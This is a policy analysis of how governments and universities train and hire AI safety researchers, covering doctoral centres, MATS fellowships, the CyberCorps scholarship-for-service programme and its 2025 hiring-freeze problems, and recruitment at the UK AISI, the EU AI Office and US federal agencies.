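A doctoral programme can specialise in techniques that frontier AI doesn't end up using. In 2019 King's College London and Imperial College London set up a programme in safe and trusted AI, built around "model-based" techniques, according to King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019). These techniques represent a system's knowledge as explicit rules or logic, which people can read and computers can check. Frontier AI then moved towards large language models, which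 are neural networks with billions of learned numbers rather than written rules. The Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *PhD programme* page still describes a focus on symbolic techniques of this kind. The programme's graduates will have learned to do research and to reason precisely about software, which is valuable, but a student who wanted to study the most capable models might, with hindsight, have chosen a different programme.

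Defenders of doctorates reply that short programmes depend on people universities have already trained. The 2024 survey partly supports this, since all the alumni who answered had degrees. The highest qualification was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. A twelve-week fellowship works because its fellows have already spent years learning mathematics and programming elsewhere.

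By the same figures, four out of five respondents didn't have a doctorate, which suggests that safety research doesn't require one. Kidd, who has a PhD in physics, doesn't believe it is necessary. Universities clearly supply researchers' earlier education, which governments can expand by funding ordinary degrees in computer science and mathematics.

The case for doctorates is stronger for senior researchers. The field needs people who can set a research direction and supervise others, and four years of independent work is one way to learn how. Some doctoral graduates will also become professors and teach hundreds of students. One MATS alumnus reported that, after they got people at their university interested in AI safety, their adviser was about to offer a course on it. Nobody seems to have compared doctoral graduates with people who spend the same four years in a safety institute, so it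 is unclear which group makes better supervisors.

Thousands of people are already partway through doctorates in machine learning, security and statistics. Paying some of them to switch to a safety topic could produce results within a year or two, whereas taking on new students means waiting four. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* does something like this for research on how AI systems cooperate. It gives students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend, so universities or other funders have to cover those. A public version would cost very little per person. The main difficulty would be finding supervisors who know the new topic.

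Short programmes can become outdated too. If hiring managers are right about AI taking over junior work, someone who learned to run standard experiments in 2025 may be slower at it than an AI agent by 2028. Training of any length is less likely to become outdated if it teaches people to decide what to measure and to notice when a result is wrong.

### Does public money train staff for companies?

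A finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should train researchers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can afford to train their own and pay more than governments do. The available data are inconclusive but give some reason to worry.

MATS says that more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and RAND, an American research institute. It doesn't say how many work at each, so we can't tell whether most are at companies. The unsigned analysis of MATS has a table of alumni who answered a 2025 survey, grouped by the programme they attended. Its rows add up to 86 of 106 people (81%) at a frontier AI company, but this figure is too unreliable to base a policy on. The same table puts 101 of the 106 at an AI safety organisation, so most people must be in both categories, and the analysis warns that successful alumni were more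 likely to respond.

Another British doctoral centre gives a rough idea of where York's graduates might go. By autumn 2025, 42% of graduates from a centre in biomedical AI had gone into industry, 42% into academia, 11% to research organisations and 5% into healthcare, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations*. The figures don't list government separately. They show that a doctoral centre can send as many people into academia as into industry, though York's subject is different and drug companies are not AI companies.

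What people do at the companies also matters. A researcher who makes Anthropic's models safer is still doing AI safety work, and the public benefits from it. Some alumni move further from the purpose of their training. Of about 157 alumni of its early programmes, MATS listed only three who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the models. For a government that wants its own evaluators, the bigger loss is that most people who finish any programme will work for someone else.

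Governments probably gain more from this arrangement than they lose currently, because philanthropic donors pay for MATS and AISI can hire its alumni. For example, Joseph Bloom, a former MATS fellow, leads AISI's work on model transparency.

AISI also takes part directly. A researcher who leads its team for stress-testing how models behave has mentored fellows, as MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes. For about an hour of a mentor's time a week, AISI can see how a possible recruit works on its own problems over three months. The fellow also gets to know a public employer, whereas many of the other mentors come from AI companies. This seems a better use of public money than paying for extra places and hoping some graduates apply. A government that does pay for places can ask for a period of public service in return, as some scholarships do.

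Britain could make an easy improvement in visa support. About half of MATS fellows are international, and MATS can arrange visas for those who go to Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for its London office. A foreign researcher who wants to spend the summer working with AISI may therefore find it easier to go to California, where most other fellows are and where several companies that might hire them have their headquarters.

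## Scholarships that require government service

A government can pay for someone's education in return for a promise to work for it afterwards. This promise, called a service obligation, is one answer to the complaint that public money trains staff for AI companies. The best-documented example in a neighbouring field is CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which the US government founded in 2000 to recruit cybersecurity specialists. The programme did well on most official measures for over twenty years. In 2025, however, agencies withdrew job offers from people whose training the government had paid for, and some of them faced six-figure debts.

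### How the CyberCorps contract works

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research and education, gives grants to universities, which choose the students. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* sets out the current terms. Undergraduates get a stipend of $27,000 a year and graduate students get $37,000. The scholarship also covers tuition and compulsory fees, and provides $6,000 a year for expenses such as conferences, books and a laptop. Support lasts up to three years. A two-year master's student therefore gets $86,000 plus tuition, or $150,000 in total if tuition is $32,000 a year.

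Students must be US citizens or permanent residents, study full-time and agree to a background check. They must also do a summer internship in the field, which the host agency pays for. The internship gives the agency time to process the student's security clearance, so losing an internship can delay a permanent job.

After graduating, students owe the government service for at least as long as they received the scholarship. They have 18 months to start a qualifying job and five years to complete the service. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), at least 70% of recipients must work for federal executive agencies. Up to 20% can work elsewhere in government or at federally funded research centres, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities, but jobs with government contractors don't count.

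Students have to find these jobs themselves, according to NSF's *FAQ*. Agencies may appoint a CyberCorps graduate without open competition, which saves time, but they don't have to appoint anyone.

A student who drops out or doesn't complete the service has to repay the grant, minus a share for any time served. Whatever they don't repay becomes a federal student loan, with interest charged from the date of the award, including the years they spent studying. The university calculates and collects the debt, keeps up to 5% for its costs and sends the rest to the Treasury. NSF can postpone the obligation for further study, family or medical leave, military service or other exceptional circumstances. It can cancel the obligation only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship, and the list doesn't mention a shortage of government jobs.

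### The record before 2025

By October 2023 the programme had produced 4,512 graduates and placed 94% of them, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024). Between 2014 and 2023 it released only 12 students from their obligations, six of them while still studying. Of the graduates who started a first job between 2015 and October 2025, more than four in five did so within six months of graduating, though this leaves out anyone who was still looking. The NSA has hired the most graduates, 846 since 2001.

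In the latest evaluation of CyberCorps, 72% of supervisors said that its graduates were better employees than others in similar positions. But universities award the scholarships on merit, so many of these graduates would probably have been good employees without the programme.

The cost is moderate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the total at about $621 million for just over 4,700 recipients in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022). That is around $132,000 each, or $66,000 per year of service for somebody who owes two years. Adding the average graduate's salary of about $85,000 gives $151,000 a year, less than the $195,200 salary that IFP assumed for a post at CAISI. The comparison slightly favours the scholarship, because IFP's figure was for more experienced staff.

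Much less is known about how long graduates stay in government after their obligation ends. In a 2024 survey of graduates who had recently completed their service, 38% had stayed in their first position for less than two years and 40% for two to three years. In a 2023 survey of people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, 31% were still in their first position. These figures probably understate how long people stay in government, because changing jobs within the same agency counts as leaving. But the surveys may also miss people who left for industry and had no reason to reply. GAO found that the response rates, 32% to 50%, were too low for reliable results. The federal personnel office (OPM), which helps run the programme, has since updated its student database to collect this information directly, though too late for the 2025 report.

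GAO also found that NSF and OPM fully met 13 of the 19 legal requirements it examined and partly met the other six. For example, OPM collected proof of employment at the start and end of a graduate's service instead of every year.

GAO's more important finding was that NSF had not identified the risks to the programme and had no strategy for managing them. The auditors had to identify the risks themselves by interviewing officials and universities, and they listed 14 risks and challenges. They warned that without a strategy, NSF could not limit the damage when something went wrong. NSF agreed with the recommendation. Less than three years later, hiring freezes strained the placement system more than ever before.

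Academics who run CyberCorps on campus complained to CSET about long waits for security clearances and uncertainty about federal hiring, which give graduates time to look at private-sector jobs. CSET recommended starting the clearance process before graduation and giving CyberCorps graduates a specific hiring preference. It also asked whether the government needed more people with PhDs, who made up less than 2% of its cyber workforce. If agencies don't want to hire PhDs, training more of them will leave graduates with a service obligation they can't fulfil.

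It is hard to say how many people CyberCorps has added to government, because nobody seems to have compared recipients with similar students who narrowly missed out on a scholarship. Some participants told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work in government. Others had not considered it before and saw the scholarship as a way to pay for their education, and these are the people the programme adds.

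### Hiring freezes and withdrawn offers

Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* reported that students began receiving cancellation notices in February 2025 for jobs at NASA, the health department and the Defense Contract Management Agency. The administration was shrinking the federal workforce, and some managers who had supervised students as interns, and might have hired them, lost their jobs or took offers to leave.

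The job market had started to tighten before that. The programme's January job fair drew 835 students and 426 agency representatives in 2024, and 946 students and 338 representatives in 2025. In July 2025 OPM advised students to "get creative" in their search and look at state and local government, but those jobs were scarce too. In August organisers told universities that they had cancelled the January 2026 fair.

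One student at Indiana University expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 in undergraduate debt. Students shared vacancies and then all applied for the same ones. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that more than 200 students had organised to look for a solution, and that several regretted joining the programme. The administration had also proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65% for fiscal 2026.

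Even a placement didn't guarantee work in the field. One participant told CyberScoop that agencies had moved several students onto immigration work during their internships. If this happened in an AI safety programme, the official placement rate would stay the same while the number of people doing safety work fell.

In early November 2025, during a government shutdown, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time to find jobs. Its spokesperson said that "no scholars have been sent to repayment", according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. She presumably meant only students affected by the freezes, because NSF's records have a category for people on repayment. OPM didn't say how long the deferment would last, and reporters were still asking about its status in December.

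That month the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened 100 places to CyberCorps students, a mixture of internships and jobs for graduates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA opens 100 cyber roles for students through CyberCorps program*. In April 2026 CISA cancelled the summer internships because Congress had not funded its parent department, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. By then a growing number of graduates were waiting for a placement. In July the Defense Department announced that it was hosting 24 university cyber scholars, with help from other agencies, in internships it called "critical" (DoW CIO, 2026). Even if all 24 were CyberCorps students, that would make up for less than a quarter of CISA's 100 places.

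It is unclear whether anybody has had to repay since OPM's statement in November 2025, or whether the mass deferment took effect. Students who graduated in May 2025 reached the end of their 18 months in November 2026, so any who still had no qualifying job would need an extension to avoid the loan.

The official placement rate is a poor measure of how recent graduates are faring, because it covers everyone who has graduated since the programme began. It was 95.3% in October 2025, slightly higher than two years earlier. If none of the next 400 graduates, about a year's worth, found a job, the rate would still be around 89%. Congress would learn more from the number of people who graduated in the past 18 months and are still looking for work.

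### Who bears the risk

Suppose a student accepts a $150,000 grant and has a 30% chance of finding no qualifying job. The expected liability is 0.3 × $150,000, or $45,000, before interest. With a 5% chance, close to the programme's historical record, it would be $7,500. The tuition and stipend are the same in both cases, so the higher risk makes the offer worth $37,500 less to the student.

The $45,000 is an average. Out of ten students in this example, seven would owe nothing and three would owe $150,000 each, which is nearly two years of an average graduate's salary before tax. A student with rich parents might accept that risk, but it would be a serious one for a student who already has undergraduate debt.

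The students also have little control over the 30%, which depends mainly on how many posts agencies open. An agency that cancels a post doesn't have to pay anything towards the student's debt, and the Treasury becomes entitled to get the grant back. A hiring freeze affects everybody at once, so students can't protect themselves by applying to more agencies.

Some penalty is justified because, without one, a student could take $150,000 from the government and go straight to a company. But a company that badly wants a graduate can pay off the debt as part of its offer, and some CyberCorps students have considered taking private jobs to repay it themselves. The penalty is therefore harshest for graduates with no other offers and weakest for those with the best alternatives, who are often the people the government most wants to keep.

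Guaranteeing graduates a job would move the risk to the employer. The Defense Department's SMART scholarship works roughly this way, offering full tuition, summer internships and a civilian job with the department after graduation (Huston 2026, *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships*). An agency that must provide a job for each scholarship has to predict its vacancies several years ahead, so it will probably offer fewer scholarships. That seems better than training people it has no plan to hire. The contract should cancel the debt if the agency withdraws the job, because the guarantee would otherwise be worth little in a hiring freeze.

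Automatic deferment is cheaper. NSF can already extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances, but it considers requests case by case. The contract could instead pause the 18-month deadline automatically whenever the government freezes hiring. This would protect students from a short interruption such as a shutdown. If the government has permanently cut the jobs, though, deferment only postpones the debt while the graduate's skills become outdated. One of the student organisers made this point about OPM's plan, telling CyberScoop that their biggest problem was the lack of federal hiring.

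A wider list of employers would help more in a long hiring freeze. The government could count work at contractors, hospitals, utilities or non-profits as service, provided the job served the programme's purpose. It would then have paid to train people who work for someone else. This might still be reasonable for cybersecurity, since a water company needs protection as much as a ministry does. The caps on placements outside federal agencies would also have to change.

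The simplest option, which some students suggested, is to waive repayment for people who tried to find a job and couldn't. Some might apply half-heartedly, wait for the waiver and join a company, but the programme could prevent most of this by requiring proof of applications and refusing the waiver to anyone who turned down a qualifying offer. If the 200 or so organised students each owed $150,000, forgiving their debts would cost about $30 million, or about 40% of the programme's 2025 budget. The true cost would be lower, because some will find jobs and others could never repay the full amount.

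Doing nothing could also make it harder to recruit students. A former White House official told Route Fifty that professors, who nominate students for CyberCorps, may stop doing so if their students end up in debt. NSF paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and lifted the pause in January 2026, so universities are now recruiting students who can easily find out what happened to earlier recipients.

### The extension to AI

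An early Senate bill, the AI Scholarship-for-Service Act, would have created an AI version with the same exchange of scholarships for equal periods of service, according to FedScoop's *Senate bill looks to boost AI talent in government*. A 2022 law then authorised such a programme and required NSF to study whether the government needed one.

In that study, published in 2024, NSF estimated that at least 10,000 federal employees worked with AI or had specific AI skills, and that the government advertised about 1,000 AI jobs a year. It projected that agencies would need 400 to 600 recent AI graduates in 2028 if their AI workforce grew moderately, and 1,200 to 1,900 if it doubled in five years. NSF listed "expert practitioners of AI oversight and safety" among the likely shortages but gave no separate estimate for them. Universities told NSF that a scholarship could signal "guaranteed and stable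 post-graduation employment". Both the data behind the projections and the universities' comments predate the 2025 freezes.

NSF expanded CyberCorps and renamed it CyberAICorps rather than setting up a separate AI programme. Universities now choose between two tracks. One trains cybersecurity specialists to use AI and requires at least four courses in cybersecurity and two in AI. The other trains AI specialists to protect AI systems and requires at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity. On 28 July 2026 NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, worth up to $2.5 million each and $35 million in total. After the universities' running costs, the full $35 million would pay for about 200 students at $150,000 each.

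Judging by their titles, most of the winning projects are about using AI in cybersecurity. A few are closer to AI safety, such as Vanderbilt University's programme on secure and trustworthy AI. Protecting a model from theft or tampering can prevent serious misuse, and people who know how to attack a network have much of the background needed to test whether a model can attack one. The NSA and CISA, which have orders to help measure models' cyber abilities, have hired many CyberCorps graduates. The programme could therefore supply some evaluators without anyone counting them as AI safety workers. It is less likely to produce people who can test whether a model would deceive its developers, because two cybersecurity courses and a general AI degree don't teach that.

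### A version for AI safety

CyberCorps graduates have gone to more than 300 public bodies, laboratories and universities. A scholarship for AI safety would have far fewer places to send people. CAISI is the main civilian employer, and the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would pay for at most 34 new AI posts, many of which need experienced people.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that CAISI grows to 60 staff, ten leave each year, and half of the vacancies suit new graduates. It could then take five scholarship students a year, while CyberCorps has recently been producing more than 400. A programme that trained even 50 safety specialists a year would quickly run out of government jobs for them, leaving students unable to complete the service they had promised.

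Relying on a single main employer also makes the risk to students much greater. A CyberCorps student whose offer from NASA falls through can apply to the Navy. If CAISI lost its funding or its testing work moved to another agency, every student in a small safety programme could fail to find a qualifying job in the same year. This is a realistic worry because CAISI's leadership and mission have changed often.

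The citizenship rule would also matter more. About half of MATS fellows are international, so an American scholarship with CyberCorps' conditions would exclude many of the people who currently enter the field. Such a scholarship would suit jobs that need a security clearance, but not a university research team.

A government that still wants a service obligation for AI safety should probably start with a few guaranteed posts. It should also accept work at universities and independent evaluators if a public post disappears. The training could be much shorter than a degree. MATS gives each fellow $43,200 in stipends and computing over about twelve weeks, and a government could fund a similar place in return for a year's service. With the same 30% chance of finding no job, the expected liability would be about $13,000 instead of $45,000. The agency would also have to predict its vacancies only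 a few months ahead, by which time it should know its budget.

Alternatively, the government could hire graduates first, then pay off part of their student debt for each year they stay. Nobody would owe the government money for failing to take a job it never offered. This wouldn't help people who can't afford to study, so it is a poor way to increase the number of students. But plenty of people already study computer science, and an institute that can employ only five new graduates a year would find it easier to persuade five of them to join than to finance their degrees.

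## Recruiting specialists into government

Government hiring can take so long that qualified applicants accept other jobs first. The process stops ministers from giving public jobs to friends and party supporters, and it gives applicants without connections a fair chance. But it suits a ministry that needs a hundred similar caseworkers better than a safety institute that needs one person who can test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

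### Where candidates drop out

An engineer who tests models at an AI company may not recognise the same job when the United States government advertises it, because the official category may be "Information Technology Specialist", which also covers people who run office networks.

Applicants must then compete for the post. American agencies often ask them to rate their own skills in an automated questionnaire, so a candidate who is honest about her limits can score below one who claims to be an expert in everything. The European Commission gives candidates for its contract posts a computer-based multiple-choice test. Neither method shows whether a candidate can build a good test of an AI model, and personnel staff without a technical background may not be able to judge that from a CV.

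The agency gives a successful applicant a grade, which determines her pay range. Grades often reflect how many people someone manages, so an experienced researcher who manages nobody can end up in a low one. The applicant may then need a security clearance. In September 2026, about 250 prospective hires at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

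AI companies hire much faster than government does. Specialists in this field normally start work one week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the independent body that regulates appointments to the British civil service.

As a rough illustration, suppose a candidate has a 5% chance each week of accepting another job. The chance that she is still available is 54% after 12 weeks and 26% after half a year. If several companies want her and the weekly chance is 10%, the chance that she is still available after 12 weeks is only 28%. Slow hiring therefore loses the most sought-after people first. The agency may not notice, because it still has candidates to choose from at the end.

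### Britain's recruitment exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to recruit through "fair and open competition". Section 12 allows the Civil Service Commission to make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, or for government employment schemes. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, including those for temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills (Civil Service Commission, 2024). Departments can approve many of these appointments themselves, but they need the Commission's approval in advance for those at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service and above.

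Pay Band 2 normally means directors, who run large parts of a ministry. But the Commission counts salary as well as rank, so an engineer who manages nobody can fall into the same band if their salary is high enough. Without a special arrangement, AISI would have had to ask the Commission about each of its best-paid recruits.

AISI took this problem to the Commission in 2024. Its ministry argued that the team had an urgent goal and couldn't find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments, within agreed limits, before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI's limits covered the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission gradually allowed the ministry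 to make more appointments this way.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 temporary AISI appointments for April to September 2025, each for 24 months. The appointees include the heads of testing and alignment, several software engineers and a chief information security officer. A good engineer could do some of these jobs without having worked on AI safety before, so the appointments may have brought new people into the field as well as moving specialists into government.

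Under the 24-month limit, the earliest of these appointments end in April 2027. A separate exception lets departments make some temporary staff permanent. Anyone it doesn't cover would presumably have to win an open competition to stay, so a class approval may only delay that slow process by two years.

The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations. It lists 18 appointments outside AISI: twelve lawyers at the competition regulator, four academics at the Foreign Office, a schools adviser and a digital specialist. All 18 were secondments, and some may have come through "bulk approvals", which cover groups of people the department has already named. None of the job titles suggests AI safety work, so it is unclear whether any other public body has used class approvals to hire specialists like AISI's.

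### The Incubator for AI

The Incubator for AI builds AI tools for the civil service. It doesn't do safety work, but it belongs to the same ministry as AISI and needs some of the same engineers. In February 2024 the government promised the Incubator 70 staff. It had 43 by that September, according to a minister's written answer (Clark, 2024, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*), and it had 46 in June 2025.

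A pause before the July 2024 general election caused some of the delay. In October, Clark told Parliament that recruitment would "resume shortly".

The Incubator spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) reports that the ministry blamed the underspend mainly on "delays in recruitment" in reply to a freedom of information request from the *Financial Times*. Nearly 250 people had reportedly applied for recent vacancies, so there was no obvious lack of interest. The ministry later said that it didn't recognise the claims about hiring problems and that finding the best people takes time.

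Empty posts directly explain less than a third of the £7 million underspend. The Incubator spent £3.7 million on salaries for about 45 people, or £82,000 each. At that rate, filling the other 25 posts for the full year would have cost about £2 million. Some of the remaining £5 million was probably for projects that had no staff to run them. If all of it was, each empty post held up more than twice its own salary in other spending.

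AISI had much more money than the Incubator and a mission that attracted people who cared about AI risk, so its faster growth can't be confidently credited to class approvals. It also isn't clear how much the Incubator used exceptions itself. The comparison does show that a prestigious new AI team with money and plenty of applicants can still fail to grow.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office needed similar specialists but had to hire them under the European Commission's ordinary rules.

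| When | Staff |
|---|---|
| Plan announced in May 2024 | More than 140 from the start |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 |
| Target for the end of 2025 | About 160 |
| 2026, before enforcement began | More than 140 |

The EU AI Office took up to two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. The plan comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the latest total, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave in a reply to a member of the European Parliament.

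Hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. All staff had to be EU citizens. There was also pressure to balance staff among the 27 nationalities, though one expert on EU staffing thought this was a political preference rather than a formal rule.

The most senior scientific posts were among the slowest to fill. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce Alessandro Abate's appointment until about 19 months later, just before enforcement began in August 2026. In the meantime, the EU brought in its code of practice for general-purpose models and prepared to enforce the rules.

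The Office did attract some strong researchers, including people from Google, Oxford and AISI. At least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025. Moves between the Office and AISI matter to both employers, but they don't increase the number of evaluators in Europe.

### How many of the Office's staff are technical

Over 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, and Virkkunen said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 technical staff, plus an unknown number in other units. The Office's total is probably higher than 21, since it recruited 27 "technology specialists" in 2024, but it is still likely to be well below the 100 or more technical staff at AISI.

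The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people by the end of July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some staff may have left, or the two figures may count people differently. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives a combined figure of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. This is the best figure for the people enforcing the Act at the Office, because its other units also work on matters such as promoting AI research.

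The Office is due to grow again in 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call open until 8 September, offers about 40 contract posts during that year. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report of 31 July, describes an expansion of 38 people who "will begin monitoring AI companies". These are probably the same posts. If so, the report can mislead readers about the timing, because none of the 38 was at work when enforcement began.

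Only some of the 40 posts will go to evaluators, because the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. It gives no breakdown of posts by role. The "technology specialist" category itself includes forecasters, social scientists and project managers, as well as people who attack models to find their weaknesses.

Candidates register in a database and wait for a suitable vacancy. The Commission may then invite them to take the multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing does not guarantee a job. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, so a researcher with a permanent job in London would have to give it up for a one-year contract in Brussels.

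Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech commentary, predicts that with 36 people the Office will mostly have to act on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That seems likely, because each serious investigation could occupy several evaluators for months.

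Money explains some of the difference between the AI Office and AISI. AISI started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. But a larger budget wouldn't have allowed the Office to hire an American or appoint someone in a week.

### The American talent surge

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government-wide effort to hire AI specialists, known as the AI talent surge. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2024) describes two ways the federal personnel office (OPM) let agencies hire faster. "Direct hire authority" let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for six kinds of technical and analytical job. Agencies could also make temporary appointments of up to four years outside the normal competitive system.

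Agencies used direct hiring for about 30% of their AI-related job advertisements. They hired more than 150 people in the first five months and around 250 in the first year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. They had planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025.

The official count covers "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which can include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. One of the best-known teams was a corps of 50 technologists at the Department of Homeland Security, whose tasks included making air travel easier and fighting child abuse. Most of this work, though useful, is not AI safety work. The surge could therefore have reached its target without adding any evaluators to the US safety institute.

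Nobody seems to have published how many of the 250 are still in government. Some left in 2025, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent*. Many recent recruits had been hired quickly but, like the safety institute's staff, were still on probation and so weren't protected from the new administration.

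At least one part of the surge lasted longer. The U.S. Digital Corps is a fellowship for people early in their careers, designed to end in a permanent federal job. It took on a large group in 2024, and its biggest class yet graduated in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). Because the fellowship lasts two years, most of the graduates probably joined during the surge.

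### Pooled hiring and the AI Talent Act

If ten American agencies each want a data scientist, they may run ten separate competitions and reject nine good candidates in each. With pooled hiring, the Office of Personnel Management advertises the job once, assesses the applicants and puts those who qualify on a list called a shared certificate. Any participating agency can then hire from the list without advertising again.

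The AI Talent Act, which members of both parties introduced in December 2025, would expand this system. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill* (2025), agencies would set up "talent teams" to write better job advertisements and find and assess candidates, and a central team at OPM would run pooled competitions. Subject experts would design and run the skills tests, and agencies could reuse one another's tests through an online platform. Over five years, agencies would phase out the automated questionnaires in which applicants rate themselves, apart from some published exceptions.

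The expert-designed tests may be the most valuable part for safety institutes. An engineer at CAISI can tell a good answer about model evaluation from a confident bad one, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. But marking tests takes experts away from testing models, and the lost time would matter at a centre with a few dozen staff.

Pooled hiring is less useful for rare skills. Many agencies need data scientists, but very few need someone who can investigate whether a model is hiding its abilities. CAISI might find two such people, or none, on a list of several hundred candidates. A pool would help it more in hiring software engineers, who can learn the safety part of the job from colleagues.

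OPM can try pooled hiring without the new law. In spring 2026, it shared just over 700 candidates with agencies through three certificates, according to The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*, a repost of a FedScoop report. The results show that a shared list can remove some delays but not others.

### The US Tech Force

Those 700 candidates had applied to the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technologists into government for two years each. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to have all 1,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

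By late May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. The programme's director expected more than 100 to have started by June, FedScoop (2026) reported, but about 60 had. By 17 November the number was roughly 500, half of the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well".

The gap between 200 and ten matters most for anyone designing a hiring reform. Pooling had produced candidates, and agencies had chosen the ones they wanted, but the recruits still had to get through onboarding, which an Energy Department official complained was lengthy. A faster alternative to the hiring competition doesn't help much if the paperwork afterwards takes months.

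In a post, Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme that approves cloud services, blamed veterans' preference, the legal priority that former members of the armed forces get in federal hiring. The government temporarily put him on leave afterwards. Direct hire authority avoids the ranking where this preference applies, but Congress created the preference deliberately, and a new administration can't treat it as mere red tape.

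Hiring sped up between June and November, when about 90 people a month started work. At that rate, the Tech Force would reach 1,000 people in spring 2027. It would then need about 500 new people a year just to replace those who finish their two-year terms.

Few of the 500 Tech Force recruits are likely to do AI safety work, since the programme is mainly for modernising government technology. Just 34 of them, or 7%, would fill all the new AI posts in the administration's budget request for CAISI. But the programme looks for people early in their careers, and safety organisations are short of people who can supervise them. OPM's guidance from August 2026 also sets a goal that at least a third of all outside recruits be early-career, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans*.

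### Borrowing people from other employers

A person on secondment works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, American agencies can borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. Assignments can last up to two years and may be extended by two more. The agency and the home employer agree on who pays the salary.

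Temporary assignments suit AI safety quite well. A professor can spend a year at CAISI without giving up a permanent post, then return to teach students about the work. The institute gets someone senior, which the Tech Force seldom provides. The Executive Office of the President called these assignments "excellent, but underutilized" in 2024.

Secondments don't increase the number of experts, though, and the university has one fewer supervisor for a year. The government also loses the person's knowledge when they leave, unless they have trained a permanent employee. Secondments are therefore most useful for designing a new test or starting a team, and least useful for running the same tests on every new model.

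The Act doesn't cover companies, which employ many of the people who know frontier models best. The Tech Force does bring in managers from its partner companies, but *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) pointed out that this raises the question of how they can avoid conflicts of interest. This would be a serious problem for an evaluator, because someone who expects to return to an AI company in 18 months has a reason not to embarrass it and could learn a lot about its competitors' unreleased models. A safety institute could ban secondees from testing models made by their employer or its rivals, but so few companies build frontier models that they would have little left to test.

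### Nationality, clearance and visas

AI safety is an international field, so nationality rules exclude many of its researchers from some public jobs.

| | AISI | EU AI Office | US federal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, fewer for some senior ones | EU citizens | In general, US citizens |
| Clearance | Depends on the role; usually requires several years' residence in Britain | Not among the requirements in the 2026 call | Normally for citizens only |
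| Would a visa help a foreign applicant? | Yes | No | Seldom |

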